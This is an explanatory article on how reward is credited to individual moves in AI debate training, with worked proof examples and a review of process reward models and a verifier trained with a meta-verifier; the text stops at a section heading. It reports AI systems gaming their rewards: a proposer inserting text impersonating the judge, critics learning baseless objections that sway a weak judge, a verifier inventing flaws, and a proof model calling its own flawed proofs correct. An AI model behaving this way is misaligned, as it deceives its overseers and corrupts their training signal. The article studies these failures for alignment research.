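# How to credit arguments in AI debate that are useful only for the replies they draw

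## How reward reaches a single move in a debate

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models argue about an answer, a judge decides which made the better case, and that decision becomes the reward they learn from. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In its version, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

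Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate ends there, the first debater loses, and its objection was wrong. But a judge who had forgotten about passports now knows that the trip needs an expedited one, and has better grounds for choosing Bali than before the objection. It is hard to design a reward that handles an objection like this, which is wrong but draws a useful reply.

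### Proposer, critic and judge

Recent training experiments mostly give the two debaters different jobs. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, a critic challenges it, and a judge decides whether it stands. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model to play both debaters on competition-style mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution and the critic writes a short critique; in a longer variant, the proposer then writes a rebuttal. Each of these messages is a move. The judge reads the transcript and votes eight times. The proposer receives the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic receives $1-r$, so if six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum and creates the same incentives as a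 zero-sum game.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, that only the proposer's first answer is used in deployment. The critique and the rebuttal are there to make the training signal accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would even accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer's first answers are correct.

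The judge is deliberately weaker than the debaters. People who supervise very capable systems will also be weaker than the systems they judge, as will older models that a laboratory uses to grade newer ones. Kenton and colleagues imitated the second case by using a smaller model as the judge. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself and stayed fixed during training, while the debaters soon surpassed it. Human judges would often be too slow. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

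A weak judge can still be useful because debate narrows the dispute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research claim that counts as true if most published papers on it support it. Suppose the claim is false, but the proposer says that two thirds of the papers support it. The proposer must then have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, and all of those are among the two thirds it listed as supporting the claim. A critic who picks a paper at random from that two thirds has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie, and the judge has to check only that paper instead of the whole literature.

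A reward based on a judge's verdict is only as reliable as the judge. In a toy experiment in *AI safety via debate*, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them. The debaters could not lie about the pixels, but debaters who argue in words can make false claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a strong model debated scientific and technological topics before non-experts, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 gained between five and six percentage points from reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

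### What to measure, and how to divide it

Training requires choosing a reward and a rule for assigning that reward to particular moves. People often conflate these two choices, which causes a lot of confusion about wrong objections.

The number could be a debater's success in winning over the judge, the accuracy of the judge's verdict, or the quality of the proposer's answer. Kenton and colleagues tracked all three and found that they did not always move together. When they trained a proposer with no critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned, among other tricks, to insert commentary impersonating the judge. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which proposers became more accurate even as critics learned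 to sway the judge with baseless objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) score the judge's verdicts, the critic's stance and the proposer's answers separately. Their critic may agree with the proposer, so both debaters can win the same round.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes opposed debaters, who each want the verdict to go their own way, from cooperating debaters, who both want the fewest wrong answers. When the debaters cooperate, the second objects only "for the sake of the argument", to lead the judge to the right conclusion. Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which opposed debaters can give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This is a worst case on an artificial problem, but the judge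 never misapplies its own standard, so judge error cannot explain the gap.

One possible fix is to reward the critic for accuracy instead of winning. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this by freezing the proposer and rewarding the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. The experiment also needed an answer key, which doesn't exist for the questions debate is meant to settle.

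Once the measure is chosen, we still have to decide how much credit each move gets. A well-known version of this choice arises in research on step-by-step reasoning. Outcome supervision gives the learner one reward for a whole chain of reasoning, typically based on whether the final answer is right. The learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct (*The Critical Horizon*, 2026). Process supervision adds a label for every step, which a human expert or a formal checker has to supply at some expense. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy but don't directly show which steps helped, while models that grade steps give denser feedback but can be biased or hacked. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of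 success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Debate complicates the choice because a move also affects how the opponent replies.

### A skipped step in a proof

Suppose a debate is about the true claim that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 24 for every prime number $p$ greater than 3. The proposer opens with a short proof. The expression factors into $(p-1)(p+1)$. Since $p$ is odd, both factors are even, so their product is divisible by 8. Since $p$ is not a multiple of 3, one of $p-1$ and $p+1$ is, so the product is also divisible by 3, and therefore by 24. The judge follows most of the proof and puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.6.

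The critic objects that the product of two even numbers must be divisible by 4 but not necessarily by 8, since 2 × 6 = 12. It concludes that the step is false and the proof fails. The judge's probability drops to 0.4.

The objection is wrong, because $p-1$ and $p+1$ are not just any two even numbers. But the proposer did skip something, and now supplies it. The factors are *consecutive* even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4, and together they contribute the factor of 8. The judge can check this without help and moves to 0.9. (A critic that had only asked for the missing reason would have been right. This one declared a true step false.)

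Had the critic stayed silent, the proposer might still have added the clarification unprompted. Say it does so with probability 0.2, in which case the judge reaches 0.9, and that otherwise the judge stays at 0.6. The expected final belief is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66.$$

| Point in the debate | Judge's probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| After the proposer's opening | 0.6 |
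| After the critic's wrong objection | 0.4 |
| After the reply that clears it up | 0.9 |
| At the end, on average, if the critic is silent | 0.66 |

The wrong objection adds 0.9 − 0.66 = 0.24 to the judge's final belief in the truth.

The numbers are invented, but critics do make objections like this one. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, pointing out steps that the proposer really had skipped was one of the two main strategies critics learned. Experimenters can roughly measure a judge's belief. Carro and colleagues asked judges for a confidence rating before and after each debate, and the average of repeated votes in Kenton and colleagues' set-up serves a similar purpose. But on the questions that matter, experimenters cannot observe whether the claim is true. Without that knowledge, the figure of 0.24 measures only how far the objection ended up moving the judge towards the proposer,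 and the same movement would be harmful if the claim were false.

Elasky and colleagues argue that when a judge accepts a wrong answer, training teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward the proposer had earned. The objection about the factor of 8 guards against the second, milder error, which makes it somewhat less valuable. Still, a proposer that regularly goes unrewarded for sound proofs does not learn much from them.

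### Return and advantage

In reinforcement learning, a model tries moves and adjusts to the reward they bring. A late reward can shape an early move because the model learns from each move's return, which is the sum of all the rewards it receives from that move onward. When a debate gives reward only at the end, the return of every move a debater makes is that debater's final reward.

A return by itself does not show whether the move was any good. A critic that ends with 0.3 has done well if the proposer's answer was nearly unassailable and badly if it was full of holes. Learners therefore compare the return with a baseline, and the difference is the advantage. In the notation that Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the subject, uses for expected values,

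$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the transcript so far and $a$ is the move. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the debater can expect after making that move, and $V(s)$ is the return it can expect from the same transcript on average, over all the moves it might make there. Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline can come from a second network trained to predict rewards, or, as *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains, from several attempts at the same prompt, whose results already show what an average attempt earns. (Textbooks call the second network a "critic" too. It has nothing to do with the critic in a debate.)

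Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns the final reward to a single move. The program picks a turn at random and generates the debate once up to that point. It then samples several alternative moves from the same transcript and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the alternatives at the chosen turn update the model, and everything before them is fixed context. In the variant with a rebuttal, a critique's reward therefore comes from a verdict that the judge gives after reading the proposer's reply.

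A debater trained on its whole return takes later replies into account, but this can discourage a useful objection, as the proof example shows. Suppose the proposer's reward is the judge's final probability and the critic's reward is one minus that probability. A short-sighted critic, rewarded according to the judge's belief immediately after its own move, would object, because objecting gives it 0.6 and silence gives it 0.4. A critic that learns from the whole return gets 0.1 if it objects, because the objection draws the clarification, and an average of 0.34 if it stays silent. If it currently objects half the time, its baseline is 0.22 and the advantage of objecting is −0.12, so training will make the objection rarer. The 0.24 the critic loses by objecting is exactly the amount the objection adds to the judge's belief in the truth.

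If the critic's reward were instead the judge's final belief in the truth, the same learner, again objecting half the time, would receive 0.9 for objecting and 0.66 for staying silent, so the advantage of objecting would be +0.12. This changes only the quantity being rewarded and keeps the same method of passing reward back to the move, so looking further ahead cannot by itself make useful wrong objections rewarding.

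Changing the measure does not settle how to divide the credit between the debaters. The exchange raised the judge's belief from 0.6 to 0.9, a gain of 0.3. The objection was worth 0.24 compared with silence, and the reply was worth 0.5 compared with leaving the objection unanswered. Rewarding both debaters in full would therefore total 0.74 for a gain of 0.3. The 0.24 also depends on what the proposer would have done unprompted. The objection adds nothing if the proposer always volunteers the missing reason, and 0.3 if it never does. Zhang argues more generally that a different comparison move, or a different assumption about how play continues, defines a different quantity, and that researchers should specify which one they mean by "credit".

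The critic made a false claim that moved the judge's belief 0.2 in the wrong direction, but still left the judge better informed than it would have been, on average, if the critic had said nothing. What reward should the critic receive?

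## Rewarding only the final verdict

The simplest answer is to base the critic's reward only on the final verdict. Nobody then grades the objection about the factor of 8 separately. The original debate proposal and the training runs of Kenton and colleagues both use this reward.

### Why a lie should lose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their case on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will be honest at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Each debater would tell the truth as convincingly as it could and look for details the other had missed.

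The reasoning runs backwards from the end of the debate. Picture every debate that could follow from a question as a tree, with a branch for each possible statement. The last statements should be simple enough for the judge to check. The debater who speaks last picks the statement that brings it the best verdict, the opponent one turn earlier chooses with that in mind, and so on back to the opening answer. In a debate of two statements about a question $q$, the proposer can win if

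$$\exists x\ \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if there is an answer $x$ that the judge $H$ accepts whatever critique $y$ the critic makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A false answer should lose because some line of play exposes it, and a critic that wants to win will look for that line. The judge sees only one path through the tree, but if both debaters chose their best moves, that path is evidence about all the branches they avoided.

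On this view, a move needs no value apart from its effect on the result. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. An amateur can see who won a professional game by counting the score at the end, but can't tell which moves were mistakes. A weak judge of debates is in much the same position, and when only the verdict is rewarded, the judge never has to rate a move.

When a claim is true, an ideal proposer can answer every objection, so the critic loses whatever it does. Li and colleagues prove that in their own protocol, a proposer with a correct claim can always win by answering honestly. The critic then gets no reward for either a wrong objection or silence, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other. The critic in the proof example does have a preference, but only because the judge can be more or less confident in the claim and the proposer doesn't always explain itself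 unless asked.

All this assumes that the critic can find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are false but so tangled that neither debater can feasibly locate the error. To address this, Li and colleagues let the critic object that an argument is too fragile. If a proposer says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support its claim, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under their rules, the critic can win by pointing this out. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, but only on questions that break down into parts without this fragility.

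Other theorists have found less reassuring equilibria. In Sornwanee's *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), debaters commit in turn to one of two answers, and each wants the judge to pick its own. If evidence for one answer is slightly more persuasive, two debaters will both give that answer, whether it is right or wrong, even if they would mildly prefer the judge to pick the other. Adding a third debater reverses the result in both cases. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a debate between opponents can also settle into a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information and the judge does no better than without a debate. This is the worst equilibrium, and better ones may exist, but opposed rewards don't guarantee an informative debate.

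### What the verdict pays for a wrong objection

With a reply turn, the critic in the proof example gets a reward of 0.1 for the wrong objection and 0.34 for silence. If the judge instead decides straight after the critique, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as for the short-sighted critic, so the critic should object. Changing only the turn order reverses the incentive. This is awkward because, without a reply, the objection draws no clarification and simply misleads the judge.

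Now suppose the claim is false. The proposer says that $p^2-1$ is divisible by 48 for every prime above 3, although $5^2-1$ is 24. The proposer starts from the fact that $p-1$ and $p+1$ are both even and one of them is a multiple of 4, and concludes that their product is divisible by 16. One of them is also a multiple of 3, and 16 × 3 = 48. The judge again starts at 0.6.

The critic attacks the wrong step, objecting that neither factor has to be a multiple of 4, and the judge's confidence drops to 0.4. The proposer correctly replies that of two consecutive even numbers, one is always a multiple of 4 and the other is only a multiple of 2. The judge multiplies 4 by 2, gets 8 where the proof needed 16, and drops to 0.1. The critic receives 0.9 for a mistaken objection because of the proposer's reply. If the proposer would have volunteered the same detail with probability 0.2, then had the critic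 stayed silent, the judge would have ended at 0.5 on average and the critic would have received 0.5.

| Claim and format | Critic's reward for objecting | Critic's reward for silence | Effect of objecting on the judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a reply | 0.10 | 0.34 | +0.24 |
| True, no reply | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| False, with a reply | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| False, no reply | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

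The pattern is general. Write $b_o$ for the judge's final probability that the claim is true if the critic objects, and $b_s$ for the expected probability if it stays silent. Objecting gains the critic

$$(1-b_o)-(1-b_s)=b_s-b_o.$$

This equals the objection's contribution to the judge's belief in the truth when the claim is false, and the negative of that contribution when the claim is true. A verdict reward therefore credits a useful wrong objection only when the reply hurts the proposer.

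### Whether this is a defect

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would probably not be troubled, since they see the critic only as a training device. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues a client's case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer's first answer has to withstand the critic's arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) formally defines a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. This definition fits the same view, since it places no condition on the critic's conduct.

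The proof example supports them surprisingly well. Suppose that if the proposer includes the missing reason in its opening, the judge goes to 0.9 and a wrong objection doesn't lower that. Without a critic, the fuller opening earns the proposer 0.9 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.3. With a critic that objects and no reply turn, it earns 0.9 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.5. So the objection that misleads the judge in one debate gives the proposer a stronger reason to write complete proofs in later ones. If the proposer can reply, it ends at 0.9 either way, so a reply turn makes the objection useful within the debate but removes the incentive to improve the opening, which is the only part anyone keeps.

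This defence works only if a full explanation protects the proposer. If a bold enough objection lowers the judge's score to 0.4 even when the proof states the reason, the complete proof and the one with gaps get the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing about completeness.

There is another possible defence for debates with a reply. A critic that stays silent when it has nothing good to say makes its silence informative. Suppose 60% of proofs that look like this one have true conclusions, and the critic stays silent on all of those but objects to 80% of the others. A judge who knows this can infer from silence alone that the claim is true with probability

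$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\times0.2}\approx 0.88,$$

nearly as high as the 0.9 that the clarification would have produced. The judge has then lost little by never hearing the wrong objection. But a frozen AI judge can't learn this about a critic that changes during training, so someone would have to tell it. The critic may also get worse at its job. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to point out lies, and leave an opening for one of them to start lying again.

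Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people could judge this way. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objects that the usual theory requires a judge who takes claims about large computations as true until someone disproves them, which makes sense only if training has already worked. Demski had earlier asked what such a judge should do after catching the proposer in a lie. This never happens at the honest equilibrium, so the theory offers little guidance. The lie might be a slip that doesn't affect the answer. The critic's accusations are also suspect, because a critic facing an honest proposer has no valid objections to make. A judge who gives an honest opinion may not penalize the lie, which leaves the proposer little incentive to be honest. Early in training, by contrast, both debaters say many false things, so exposing one falsehood is weak evidence about whose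 answer is right.

Irving and colleagues would instruct the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the original question goes unanswered. Paul Christiano, replying to Demski, described a stricter rule from OpenAI's experiments in 2019. When the debaters disagreed about a step, they debated that step, and the judge decided the whole debate on it. Under this rule, a critic who disputes a true step loses. That is the correct result in the example with the factor of 8, but in the example with 48 it leaves the false claim standing, because the rule gives no credit for what the reply revealed. Christiano added that a newer version returned to the original question once the debaters had settled the step.

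### Demski's scoring and the reply from Rohin Shah

Demski also proposed a different reward, in which the judge rates each new contribution after it is made, assuming nobody will defeat it. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal of the previous argument and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. A debater loses 2 points if the other side apparently defeats their argument. Scores accumulate, and the debate may stop at random after each turn. The game is not zero-sum, because a successful rebuttal takes 2 points from one side and gives the other only 1.

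The penalty of 2 is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose the debate stops after any turn with probability $p$, and the penalty is 1 instead. A debater with no honest reply left can still bluff. The bluff earns 1 point, and if the debate continues, the opponent exposes it and the debater loses 1. The expected gain is $1-(1-p)=p$, so bluffing always beats conceding. With a penalty of 2, the expected gain is $1-2(1-p)=2p-1$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so conceding is better. Past mistakes don't change this calculation, so a debater that has already lied has no special reason to defend the lie.

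This scoring does not reward a wrong objection that draws a useful reply. If the judge accepts the objection about the factor of 8 as decisive and then accepts the reply, the critic gains 1 and loses 2, and the proposer loses 2 and gains 1. Both finish at −1, but they would have stayed at 0 if the critic had said nothing. Demski wanted to keep dishonest arguments out of the debate, and this scoring keeps out useful wrong objections too.

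Critics of the proposal worried about collusion. Beth Barnes, Christiano's co-author on obfuscated arguments, replied that debaters may have an incentive to cooperate against the judge if the game is not zero-sum. Vojtech Kovarik had made a related point, which Demski quotes, about a debater that notices a fatal flaw in the other's proposal. Explaining the flaw would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should explain it if a confused judge declares a draw, but keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose. Demski thought the fear of collusion attributed too much human-like planning to training, because a learner that considers only its immediate reward will defect in a prisoner's dilemma even though both players would do better by cooperating.

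Rohin Shah, who later worked on the experiments with Kenton and colleagues, asked why ordinary zero-sum debate wouldn't already favour honesty. He argued that a losing debater may prolong the debate but won't win by doing so. Demski answered that it might, if every argument has some reply that looks convincing. The two sides could then trade apparent refutations indefinitely, and whoever spoke last would win.

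Shah's response was the most damaging. If every honest argument has a convincing dishonest rebuttal, then nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring based on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski's version might even make things worse, because the first debater could open with a lie and the second, knowing the truth, might concede anyway. An honest rebuttal would earn the second debater 1 point but risk losing 2 to another lie, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that second lie succeeding is below one half. Demski agreed that this was "really bad".

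Demski then retreated to the claim that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find during training than honest rebuttals. Shah accepted that this could support debate in practice. But as Demski recognised, it supports zero-sum debate too, because a debater that struggles to find lies can't keep bluffing forever. Demski added a note to the original post conceding that "I don't provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring", which seems right. Zero-sum debate has the better argument in this exchange, but it depends on the same unproven premise as the 2018 proposal, that lies are harder to sustain than to refute.

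### When conceding pays

When only the verdict is rewarded, a critic gets a different reward for conceding than for staying silent. Suppose the critic openly agrees that the claim about 24 is true, and the judge finds this as convincing as the clarification. The judge's confidence in the claim is then 0.9, and the critic gets 0.1. With a reply turn, this is the same reward as for the wrong objection and much less than for silence. Without a reply turn, the critic gets 0.6 for objecting, 0.4 for silence and 0.1 for conceding. So a critic whose reward is one minus the proposer's has no reason to concede openly unless every alternative would leave the judge even more convinced.

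Kenton and colleagues saw critics learn this. Early in training their critic often conceded, and by the end it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while another told it to present the strongest case against the proposer. Training led to the same adversarial behaviour with both prompts. Allowing draws, which might have let the critic stop attacking without losing, did no better in preliminary trials than training the proposer with no critic, and possibly did worse.

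The form of the verdict also matters. Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater that is behind has reason to gamble. Suppose the judge rules for the proposer whenever its probability is above 0.5, and the proposer botches its reply one time in ten, leaving the judge at 0.4. A silent critic always loses, while a critic that makes the wrong objection wins a tenth of the time, so it does better by objecting. If the critic's score is instead one minus the judge's probability, objecting gives an average score of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.6=0.15$, still well below the 0.34 for silence. The all-or-nothing verdict therefore encourages the useful objection, but it rewards the critic only in the one debate in ten where the objection fools the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores to discourage such gambles, though the judge must then do more than name a winner.

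Another option is to treat the debaters at each turn as a separate pair, with the judge naming a winner for every pair. The debater at turn seven would then have no stake in defending a false statement from turn two, and could admit the mistake. But the judge would have to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good, which may be much harder than deciding who won the debate.

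## Grading each move on its own merits

The alternative to rewarding the verdict is to grade each move by itself. The critic in the proof example declared a true step false, which is a mistake however the proposer answers. A step reward based on correctness therefore gives that objection nothing. It also gives nothing to the mistaken objection in the debate about 48, which earned 0.9 from the verdict.

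The argument for this rule is that training makes rewarded moves more common, so a critic that gets credit for a helpful false objection will make more false objections, including in debates where nobody corrects them. When one model plays both debaters, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, it could also learn as critic that false statements are rewarded, and then make them in its answers as proposer.

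*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) makes a similar case about reasoning in general. Grading each step directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while grading the result rewards a proxy that a model may learn to exploit. Step grades also help on hard problems, where most attempts contain a mistake and a failing grade for the whole attempt gives little information.

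### Step labels from people and from completions

A process reward model learns to score each step of a solution. To train one, Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels. Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver. This is an easier test of the scores than training would be, because the solver had no chance to learn to exploit their errors.

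To get a positive label, a step had to be correct and move the solution forward. Early in the project, some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress. A critic rewarded just for saying true things could also keep making points that barely advance the debate.

The labellers usually stopped at the first negative step, which saved them work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because it can be unclear what "correct" means after an earlier step has gone wrong. The convention works poorly for debate. In the proof example, the first false statement is the objection, so the labelling would end there and the clarification would get no label.

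To avoid the expense of human labels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an estimate. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution from that step $N$ times (eight in their experiments), and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of completions that succeed,

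$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds. When Mistral-7B, a small language model, trained on step scores learned from hard labels, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training on a reward model for final answers raised it to 81.8%.

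These labels already credit a step by what comes after it. The critic's objection can be treated as a step and the rest of the debate as its completion. If the judge votes for the true claim with a probability equal to its final belief in that claim, the wrong objection has an expected soft label of 0.9 and silence has 0.66. The critic would get the same rewards if it were paid the judge's final belief in the truth. The hard label almost always counts both as good steps, because at least one of eight completions ends in a correct vote more than 99.9% of the time in either case.

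The name "process reward model" therefore covers both models that estimate whether a step is correct and models that estimate the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from it. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a model that learns from completions estimates the second, which can differ a lot from the first. The labels also change with the completer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,000 solutions with two completers. The two sets of labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and matched less often on longer solutions. In a debate, the label on an objection would likewise depend on how well the current proposer replies.

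### Errors that a later step corrects

Newer reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and recover, so anyone who labels their steps has to decide how to treat the mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others with errors that a later step corrected. The models' accuracy in recognising the solutions as correct was 0.98, 0.93 and 0.79 on the error-free solutions, but 0.88, 0.59 and 0.27 on the self-corrected ones. Yang and colleagues blame the labelling convention of assuming that everything after the first mistake is wrong.

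They replaced it with two rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. They had OpenAI's o1 model apply these rules, and human inspectors accepted 96.3% of its labels. A reward model trained on the labels reached an F1 score of 0.828 on individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. F1 is high only when a model makes few mistakes of either kind. The test labels also came partly from o1, which may inflate the result.

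*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about audio, has a similar rule and also traces a propagated error to its source. If the proposer had accepted the objection about the factor of 8 and withdrawn its claim, the withdrawal would be a wrong step whose root cause was the critic's false statement.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from completion-based labels and remove the credit that a useful wrong objection would earn. They hold that correctness is a property of the step itself and should not depend on who finishes the solution. A language model reads each successful completion and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under review. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the proof example, every successful completion contains the proposer's correction of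 the objection, so the objection's soft label would drop from 0.9 to 0.

This filter brought the labels closer to human ones. The largest gain was for one of seven solution-writing models, where F1 rose from 0.521 to 0.685. Xie and colleagues then tested reward models on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution. Training on the filtered labels raised the average score from 30.4 to 44.3 out of 100. Further rounds, in which the model revised labels that differed strongly from its predictions, raised it to 57.4. One test solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on unfiltered labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, while the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6.

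Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, also object to scoring a step by what follows it. Their reward model learns from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. It averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the same base model with Math-Shepherd's labels. To handle corrections, they propose (but do not test) removing retracted claims after each step and scoring what remains. A step would get blame if it makes an error more likely and credit if it makes one less likely. In the proof example, the critic would get only blame, and the proposer would get credit for clearing up the objection.

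This seems right for a model working alone, because a solver that calls 481 prime and later corrects itself usually gains nothing from the mistake. In a debate, though, a mistake can prompt the correction. Without the objection, the proposer would have explained the factor of 8 only one time in five, and none of these labelling rules accounts for that.

### Paying a verifier only for real flaws

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, met the problem of wrong objections directly when it trained a model to criticise proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof should get 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is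 $s'$, the verifier's score reward is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

At first, the verifier's reward was this number multiplied by $R_{\text{format}}$, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward did not depend on the list of flaws, so when given a bad proof, the verifier could invent a flaw, give the right low score and collect the full reward. The critic in the debate about 48 does much the same thing when it attacks a true step and correctly concludes that the proof fails.

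Shao and colleagues fixed this with a second grader, the meta-verifier. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the listed flaws really existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became a third factor in the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Shao and colleagues multiply the factors, so a verifier rated 0 for inventing flaws gets no reward, even when the score is perfect. If they had added the factors, the verifier could have kept part of its reward.

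Suppose an expert gives the proof about 24 a score of 0.5, because it omits a detail, and the proof about 48 a score of 0. Suppose also that the meta-verifier gives 0 to an analysis whose only reported flaw is invented and 1 to an accurate one. If the critic uses the right layout, its rewards are as follows.

| Critic's analysis | Critic's score for the proof | Reward without the meta-verifier | Reward with it |
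|---|---|---|---|
| 24: declares a true step false | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 24: points out the missing reason | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 48: declares a true step false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 48: points out that $5^2-1=24$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both wrong objections earn nothing, even though the proposer's reply to each leaves the judge better informed. But a critic that notices the gap in the proof about 24 can point out that the proposer gave no reason for the factor of 8. That objection is true, earns the full reward, and would probably draw the same clarification. The rule does little harm when the critic can tell a gap from an error, and more when the critic believes its mistaken objection.

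On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. So the verifier did not need invented flaws to score proofs well. But the quality ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so part of the rise may only show that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

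Shao and colleagues also trained the proof-writing model to find gaps in its own proofs. When they asked it to review its own work, it tended to declare a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required it to submit a review with each proof. For a response in the right format, the reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times $R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$ for the review. A proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the review is accurate and nothing if the review calls the proof perfect. In the debate about 24, the proposer would earn 0.62 for its original opening with an accurate note about the missing reason, and 1 for a complete proof that it correctly rates as complete. This gives it an incentive to write the complete proof even if no critic points out the gap.

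### A grader that knows more than the judge

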